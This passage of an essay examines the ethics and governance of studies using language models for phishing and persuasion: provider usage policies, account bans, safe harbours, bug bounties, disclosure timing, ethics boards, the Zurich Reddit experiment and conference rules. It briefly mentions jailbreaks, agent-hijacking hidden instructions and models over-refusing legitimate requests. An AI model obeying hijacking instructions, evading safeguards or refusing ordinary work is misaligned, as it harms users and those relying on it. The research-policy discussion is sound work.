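Reporting a finding can also be risky for researchers, because it may amount to admitting that they broke the provider's rules. OpenAI prohibits using ChatGPT agent for phishing, for impersonating people or organisations without consent, and for concealing the role of AI in an interaction. Anthropic forbids using agents to generate content that leads to phishing or social engineering, to create websites that mimic legitimate ones, or to profile people by sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Read literally, these rules cover most stages of a spear phishing study. OpenAI's rule on concealment would also cover a chatbot that poses as a human friend, as in the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

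Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who use its models through cloud companies and authorised resellers, so researchers can't avoid it by buying access that way.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), or about 7,900 a day, which is too many for staff to look closely at each one. The total does not show how many belonged to researchers, but a research team's requests for phishing emails look much like a fraudster's. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies suspending accounts during public interest research. One of these companies, Midjourney, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

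A ban can stop a team's other research too. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Longpre and colleagues observed that many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers, because no provider could cut them off. If researchers choose models to avoid losing access, they will produce less evidence about the models most people use.

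Running a model locally also keeps participants' data away from the provider. Francia and colleagues instead sent participants' work details to OpenAI. The researchers had not agreed to let OpenAI train models on the data, but it may have kept a copy in its standard logs for detecting abuse. Its staff may be especially likely to read requests for phishing emails, because OpenAI keeps the logs to detect such requests. OpenAI lets some organisations change this monitoring or have it retain no data. A team that handles personal details should ask for such an arrangement before recruiting anyone, and tell participants about the logs if it doesn't get one.

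### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

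When Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal, Meta and Anthropic had protections for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. A researcher whose results embarrassed one of these companies would therefore have to rely on that company's judgement. Longpre and colleagues wanted the decision to be open to outside challenge. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal.

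These promises would cover only part of a phishing study. A provider can agree not to sue over the prompts, but it can't waive the rights of a bank whose name appears in an email, or of the person who receives it. It also can't protect anyone from criminal charges under anti-fraud law. The proposed rules require researchers to respect privacy and avoid harming users, so a team that mistreated its participants could lose the protection.

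In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour builds partly on a US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main US computer misuse law. It gives companies common wording for authorising tests, but it can protect researchers only from companies that adopt it.

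### Reporting programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's programmes show which findings a provider will treat as repairable. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports about misuse and safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers, for example, a hidden instruction that hijacks someone's AI agent, if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) are out of scope. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

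A research team with click data from a phishing study could probably show the harm, but it would find it harder to name a specific fix unless it had found something like the broken filter for bank alerts. The team couldn't use OpenAI's policy on technical security flaws instead, because OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses from that policy and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels".

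Biology is an exception. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety tests. OpenAI can evidently define a test, pay people to break it and treat a successful jailbreak as a safeguard failure when it considers the danger serious enough. It could do the same for fraud, for example by using a fixed set of requests for scam messages to test the model's safeguards rather than its ability to write.

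Asking permission first is probably the safest course for researchers. OpenAI's disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for security testing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's latest usage policy, in force since November 12, 2026, adds a Cyber Verification Program for dual-use research. Researchers should ask whether the programme covers experiments on people, because earlier protections for security research mostly concerned software. They should also keep a copy of the rules that applied during their study. OpenAI changed its rules eight days after Anthropic's policy took effect, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

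Applying for special access has its own drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues reported an impression among researchers that personal connections helped people get into companies' access programmes, and that others might never hear back. A team that depends on such a programme may also hesitate to publish findings that reflect badly on the company. Permission to test is therefore most useful when the company also promises in writing not to restrict research because the findings may hurt its interests. This promise is one of the commitments Longpre and colleagues drafted.

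### Can companies use notice to delay or shape findings?

Advance notice gives a company time to protect its reputation as well as its users. It could ask for repeated extensions, press the researchers to soften their conclusions, or suspend their account before they finish. The company also has a commercial reason to resist stricter safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

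The 2023 team risked a delay by making Google's confirmation of a repair a condition for publishing the Bard prompts. A fixed publication date would have avoided that risk. Researchers can allow one extension if the provider shows that a repair is under way, and publish on time if it doesn't answer. OpenAI would have little reason to object to these terms, since its own policy allows it to publish when another company fails to act.

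The provider needs the requests, the outputs, the model's version and the dates, but not the paper itself, with its conclusions and its comparison with the provider's competitors. The report should also leave out participants' personal data. On its page for reporting security incidents, OpenAI says that information must be shared "unconditionally", so researchers can't count on attaching restrictions later.

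A provider might respond to a report by blocking only the exact requests in it. The model would then pass the researchers' test but remain just as useful to a fraudster who phrased things differently. Researchers can check for this by reporting half of their test requests and keeping the other half private. If the model starts refusing only the reported requests, the fix was too narrow.

It is usually better to finish collecting data before sending the report, because a provider might change its model in response. Ji and colleagues compared many models on the same tasks, and a change to one model partway through would have spoiled the comparison. Waiting is not better if the team discovers something so dangerous that a delay would put people at risk. If researchers take these precautions, the danger of company influence justifies setting conditions on notice but not withholding it.

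### What would show whether notice works

The existing cases don't show whether private reports make models safer. Google said it had retrained Gemini, but that statement doesn't establish that the model became safer. A useful record would list what each team reported and when, how the provider responded, and what it changed. It would also include results for the same requests before the report, after the promised fix, and on the provider's next model, along with results for requests the team had kept private. It should also show how often the model refused legitimate requests, because a provider can make any safeguard look effective by having the model refuse almost everything.

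Even a complete record would not show which weaknesses disappeared because of a report, since providers update their models constantly and some weaknesses disappear without one. A coordination centre of the kind Longpre and Appel propose could measure the effect of reporting by forwarding a random half of its less serious reports immediately and the rest after 60 days. Researchers would test every weakness again just before the second half was forwarded. If 60 percent of the weaknesses forwarded immediately had disappeared, compared with 30 percent of the others, about 42 in each group would be enough to detect the difference with the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level. Several weaknesses in one model may share a cause, so the number needed would be higher.

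Researchers could hold back some reports to model providers for 60 days to test whether reported weaknesses disappear faster than unreported ones. This is acceptable only for weaknesses that give criminals little they don't already have. For those, the test would be worth doing, because every team that waits 90 days to publish accepts a delay without knowing whether it helps. If reported weaknesses disappeared no faster than the others, researchers would have little reason to delay publication for a provider, though they should still warn the banks and email services that can act on the findings.

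## Who reviews the work and what force the review has

A provider usually hears about a phishing study only after it has started, so someone else has to decide beforehand whether it should run. That may be an ethics board that can refuse the study, a committee that can only advise, or a company that wants the results.

### Three approvals for much the same test

In three of the studies described earlier, researchers sent employees simulated phishing without asking for their consent, and each team got permission from somebody different.

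| Study | Who gave permission | What they could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | An ethics board, through a consent waiver | The researchers' plan | The research, but not the employer's own phishing tests |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | The partner company | The messages and the names of those who clicked | The whole test |
| Czybik and colleagues | The university's administration, security officer and personnel council, and two data protection officers | The design, the use of personal data or the conditions for staff, depending on their role | The whole exercise, at least for the administration and the council |

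The board that reviewed *Content, Nudges and Incentives* was the only one of these reviewers whose job is to protect research subjects, but its reach was limited because the employer had already run phishing tests for years. If the board had refused the waiver, staff would probably have kept receiving fake emails without anyone studying the results.

The researchers did not ask an ethics board to review *Phishing in Organizations* because the company anonymised the data before passing it on. Anonymising the data protects employees' privacy from the researchers, but it does not address an employee's objection to being tricked. It would also be a weak reason to skip review under the American rule (which did not apply to this Swiss study), because people studied through an intervention count as human subjects even if the data do not identify them. The company could see more than any ethics board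 and could have stopped the test on any day, but it wanted the results and employed everyone who might have complained.

Czybik and colleagues had no ethics board to ask. The personnel council was a demanding substitute and set conditions on notice, debriefing and anonymity. Reviewing research was not the council's purpose, but it represented the people who would receive the emails, and the exercise needed its agreement. Many ethics boards also have the power to withhold approval but don't represent the people being studied.

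None of these reviewers clearly had the task of deciding whether to release the prompts.

### A board that saw no human subjects

An ethics board can stop a study only if it decides that the study falls under its authority. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a free operating system, to test whether such flaws could get into the system. This was effectively social engineering, because the researchers posed as honest contributors to get the maintainers to accept code that would harm their own project.

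*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes how review failed for a study that drew objections from the Linux community. The researchers did not realise that they were enrolling people without consent, so they did not consult their ethics board. They did so after peer reviewers advised it, and the board decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the community objected.

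Sri Ramulu and colleagues also read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Of the 116 that involved human subjects, all but 17 mentioned approval by a review board. In nine papers, the team said it had wanted a review but had no access to a board. Only 52 of the other 1,038 papers (5 percent) mentioned a board's approval. A study in which a model writes phishing emails that nobody receives belongs to the group without human subjects.

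Most papers (839) did not discuss ethics. Many of these contained proofs or proposed better system designs, so the omission is often harmless. But only 159 papers weighed risks against benefits, which is the least one would expect from a team that has built a working attack tool. Published papers may understate how much thought went into a study, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues acknowledge, and they can't show which studies researchers abandoned for ethical reasons.

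Teams without a review board often turn to the Menlo Report, as the team in the false login alert study did. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived without naming a replacement. Archiving the report doesn't make its principles less sound, but nobody is now responsible for updating them for language models.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

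Researchers at the University of Zurich had a committee to consult but went against important parts of its advice. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it.

The experiment tested persuasion rather than fraud, and nobody asked the forum's members for money, a password or a click. But the accounts posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. For some comments, another model first inferred the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, which produced a profile much like that of a target in a spear phishing study.

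The faculty's ethics committee assessed the project in April 2024 and, according to the university, considered it exceptionally challenging. The committee recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the university held the researchers themselves responsible for the project.

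The team told the forum's moderators only after collecting the data. They admitted breaking the rule on AI comments and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. These are the usual arguments for hiding a study's purpose, but they don't explain why the team needed to invent a rape victim.

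The moderators also reported that the team had planned to use arguments based on values but switched to personalised ones without returning to the committee. If this is right, the committee advised on a milder experiment than the one that took place.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee investigated and issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. In late April 2025 the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment, and Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments.

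Withholding the paper may have deterred others, but it did not help the people the team had already deceived, and it removed the public benefit that was supposed to justify deceiving them. The promised coordination with communities would be a real improvement, because it would have let moderators object before the first comment appeared. Stricter scrutiny would help less if the committee's conclusions remained advisory.

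OpenAI had used a less deceptive design, testing its models on opinions from the same forum but showing the replies to human evaluators instead of posting them. Such a test measures how persuasive a reply looks, not whether anyone changes their mind, so it could not have fully answered the Zurich team's question. A reviewer with binding authority would have had to decide whether measuring actual changes of mind justified deceiving the forum's members, but the Zurich researchers made that decision themselves.

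### What conferences require

Unlike the Zurich committee, conferences can refuse to publish a paper, and careers in computer security depend heavily on publishing at the leading ones. But conferences make this decision after the experiment is over.

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for the November 2026 ACM CCS conference, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced how the rules developed. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, the earliest from 1998, and 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms. They also interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

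USENIX Security was the first of these conferences to mention ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence in 2013. The other three followed by 2017. From 2022, conferences began to set up research ethics committees, partly in response to the Linux affair. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members put questions to its authors. The committee can only make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs decide whether to reject the paper.

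USENIX Security has changed its demands on authors in each of the last three editions.

| Edition | Ethics statement | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Required in every paper | Chairs may reject the paper without review |
| 2026 | Required, as an appendix of up to one page that analyses stakeholders or justifies another approach | The same, and also if the statement is inadequate or has the wrong title |
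| 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Reviewers may ask for more information |

In 2025, USENIX described its guidelines as a starting point that authors did not have to follow precisely. The 2026 version was stricter. It told authors that an ethics board's approval is no substitute for their own analysis, because boards are not expected to know computer security well. It also told them that citing an earlier study that used the same procedure is not enough. A team that wants to send students emails that appear to come from their friends therefore can't justify doing so by citing the researchers at Indiana University who did it in 2005.

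The 2026 guidelines also call it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then explain in the paper how others might avoid it. The rule is useful for deception studies, which often end by recommending a better debriefing than their participants received. Authors had to keep the appendix in the final version of an accepted paper so that readers could check their reasoning.

For 2027, USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which would leave authors and reviewers more time for new or substantial risks. Little analysis is sensible for a paper on faster encryption, but it is less clear whether phishing studies belong in the same category. Researchers have sent simulated phishing emails for two decades, so a team could call its method established even if it now uses a language model to exchange friendly messages with each participant for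 a week.

In 2026, ACM CCS required an ethics section only from papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those on human subjects or user data. This covers any phishing test on volunteers, but a team that generates 1,000 phishing emails and sends none might conclude that it needs no section. Hantke and colleagues quote an interviewee as saying that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. A rule that lets authors decide whether their work raises ethical concerns will miss some of those papers. CCS also told authors that a board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show ethical conduct.

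### Did one paper in five fail the ethics rule?

Hantke and colleagues write that the 2025 requirement surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20 percent in the first of that year's two submission rounds, mainly because papers lacked an ethics section. They cite a message from the conference's chairs.

Doupé (2025) quotes the figures from that message in workshop slides titled *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. The chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7 percent) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. The 245 rejections exceed 20 percent of first-round submissions only if that round had fewer than 1,225, which is slightly more than half of the year's total. The rate given by Hantke and colleagues is therefore plausible.

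The reason they give is harder to confirm, because the sentence Doupé quotes covers violations of every submission policy, including those on length and anonymity, and does not break the rejections down by cause. Missing ethics sections may well have been the main cause, since the requirement was new.

The requirement was also easy to miss. An August 2024 version of the call mentioned only an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations" and open science, while the web version described the discussion as mandatory. For the second round, the USENIX submission policies required a separate section with a fixed title immediately before the references, and listed this as a change. If the two rounds were equally large, the share of papers rejected for breaking the rules fell from about 21 percent to 9 percent. Authors evidently learned to follow the rules, but the drop is not evidence that they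 treated participants better.

### Reflection or a copied paragraph

Whether the rules work depends on what they are for. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed named four sets of goals:

- preventing harm to people and organisations outside the research community
- building shared norms within that community
- making individual researchers think about ethics
- protecting the field's reputation and, in extreme cases, the conference from legal liability

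Rejecting a paper after a cruel phishing test protects the conference's reputation and may discourage other teams from running similar tests, but it does not help the people who received the emails.

A compulsory ethics section is meant mostly to make researchers think about their own work, and the interviews give mixed evidence on whether it does. More than half of the interviewees said such sections helped them reflect on their work, and one said the 2025 requirement had made them think more about ethics than any other conference had. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could lead to minimal effort, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines change every year.

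This is a fair warning, though 20 interviews can't show how common copying is, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the sections compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions and a short checklist that authors could use to find out whether their paper is exempt. USENIX has decided not to keep the sections compulsory for 2027.

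Reviewers of phishing studies could make it harder to copy ethics statements by asking what the team changed because of its ethical analysis. A team that removed unsuitable emails or withheld a tool can answer in two sentences. A general paragraph on risks and benefits will not answer the question, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### Companies, institutes and independent researchers

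All of this assumes that the researchers work at a university or want to publish at a conference. A company that pays for its own tests often falls outside the American rule, and if it publishes the results in a report on its new model, no conference reviews them either.

Companies can set up their own committees, such as Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which has reviewed a number of the company's experiments on people. Government institutes can work with universities, as the UK AI Security Institute did with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere on an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, most of whom discussed politics with a language model. Like the Zurich experiment, it tested persuasion and not fraud. Such a partnership can bring in a university's ethics committee, which has no stake in the model.

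An internal committee has some advantages over a university board. Its members can examine an unreleased model, including a version with its safeguards removed, and they may understand what harm the model's messages could do if misused. But they have the same conflict of interest as the employer in *Phishing in Organizations*, because their colleagues want the results. To judge how much to trust the committee's approval, an outsider would need to know who appoints the members, whether they can refuse a study or only advise, and whether they review the attack material as well as the treatment of participants. A company could publish this information without revealing anything about its models.

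Independent researchers may have no conflict of interest, but they also have no ethics committee. In the United States they can pay a commercial ethics board, though this is expensive without a grant. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX told such researchers to state that they had no access to a board. Its 2025 guidelines had also encouraged them to describe how they dealt with ethical questions instead, which was more useful because readers learn nothing about a study from the fact that its researchers had no board.

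Working with a university is another way to get an ethics review. It gave the Reuters journalists who tested scam emails on older people access to Harvard's ethics board.

### Reviewing studies before they run

Several interviewees pointed out that conference committees see a study when it is too late to change it. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while planning their work, but at least four senior ones thought this infeasible because reviewers are already overloaded. Two senior interviewees said that a service for such questions had closed because few people used it. They suspected that the researchers who most need advice are often those who don't think about ethics beforehand. If so, voluntary early review will mostly attract careful teams.

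Early review would therefore have to be compulsory for some studies, and its decisions binding. The Zurich case is the best argument for this, because the researchers went ahead even though the committee had identified the main problems seven months before the first comment appeared. The decisions would also have to cover later changes to the design, or a team could get approval for a mild experiment and then run a harsher one.

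A reviewer whose decisions are binding can also be wrong. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that boards typically work across disciplines and often lack expertise in computer security. The Minnesota board decided that a study designed to trick people did not involve human subjects. Another board might forbid a harmless survey because the word "phishing" alarms it. Researchers should be able to appeal, and at least one reviewer should have run a phishing study.

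Preregistration is a milder reform. Researchers file their plan before they collect any data, so that others can later compare it with what they did. Hantke suggested this for security research in an earlier paper (2024), following the practice in medicine and the social sciences. A registered plan would have let anyone who checked see a switch to personalised arguments. A public plan could warn the participants in a phishing study, but researchers could file it under seal and open it at the debriefing. But preregistration would only have shown whether the Zurich researchers deceived people in the way they had planned, not whether the plan was ethical.

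Shared review boards could help teams that have none, such as the one in Braunschweig. Hantke and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Dirksen and co-authors for federated boards that would review studies early. They also asked their interviewees to rate some related ideas from 1 to 5:

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside ethics experts on conference committees | 4.60 |
| Teaching material for specific research methods | 4.60 |
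| One ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 |
| A badge for papers with thorough ethical analysis | 2.45 |

The interviewers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, so the ratings show what researchers would like, not what they would be willing to run. A single committee for all the conferences would need funding and someone accountable for its decisions, and the conferences have different managers. But it could make decisions more consistent across conferences. One interviewee had seen one conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Some interviewees suggested a compromise in which a joint body sets common principles and each conference decides its own cases.

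The argument for lighter rules is that stricter ones create too much work. Submissions to the four conferences have more than doubled since 2020. Two interviewees pointed out that few papers had ever raised serious ethical concerns and objected to burdening everyone because of them. This argument is strong against requiring a stakeholder analysis from a cryptographer, but weak against early review of studies that deceive people, because there are far fewer such studies.

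About one in ten of the papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read involved human subjects. If the same was true of the 2,385 submissions to USENIX Security in 2025, about 240 of them involved human subjects. A board that assigned two reviewers to each, for three hours apiece, would need about 1,440 reviewer hours a year. Most of those studies are interviews or ordinary surveys, so a board that reviewed only deceptive studies would need much less time. It could also review projects that build tools for profiling and deceiving strangers, whether or not anybody tests the tools on people.

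The best arrangement would therefore combine a strict rule for this small group with light rules for everyone else. Conferences could enforce the strict rule by refusing to publish a deceptive study unless an independent reviewer had approved it before the first message was sent. Leading medical journals took a similar step in 2005 when they stopped accepting new clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The rule would not bind a company that publishes its own reports. Reviewers would also need to answer within weeks, or the model under test might be obsolete before the study began.

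### Testing the reviewers

The recent changes at USENIX Security offer a better way to test whether stricter review works than counting scandals, which are too few to show it. Researchers could collect the papers on human participants from the 2025, 2026 and later editions, remove the ethics statements and dates, and ask independent raters what each team did, including whether it debriefed everyone, whether someone checked the messages before they went out, and whether the team withheld anything that would work against strangers.

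If these practices are no worse once the appendix is voluntary, the compulsory version added little except paperwork. Papers from the other three conferences would show whether practices were changing everywhere for some other reason. The comparison should continue beyond 2027, because many teams submitting to that year's conference planned their studies under the stricter rules.

A shared board could test early review by giving every team the same kind of written comments but making them binding for only a random half. It should keep the right to stop any study that threatens serious harm. If nearly all the teams in the advisory half followed the advice, binding power would matter only for rare cases like the one in Zurich. If many ignored it, the argument for binding review would be much stronger. The board should also record how long each decision took and how many teams gave up.

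Before review boards' decisions on phishing studies become binding, several boards should independently review the same set of proposals. If they mostly refuse the same ones, researchers have some reason to accept a refusal. Otherwise, whether a study goes ahead would depend largely on which board reviewed it.
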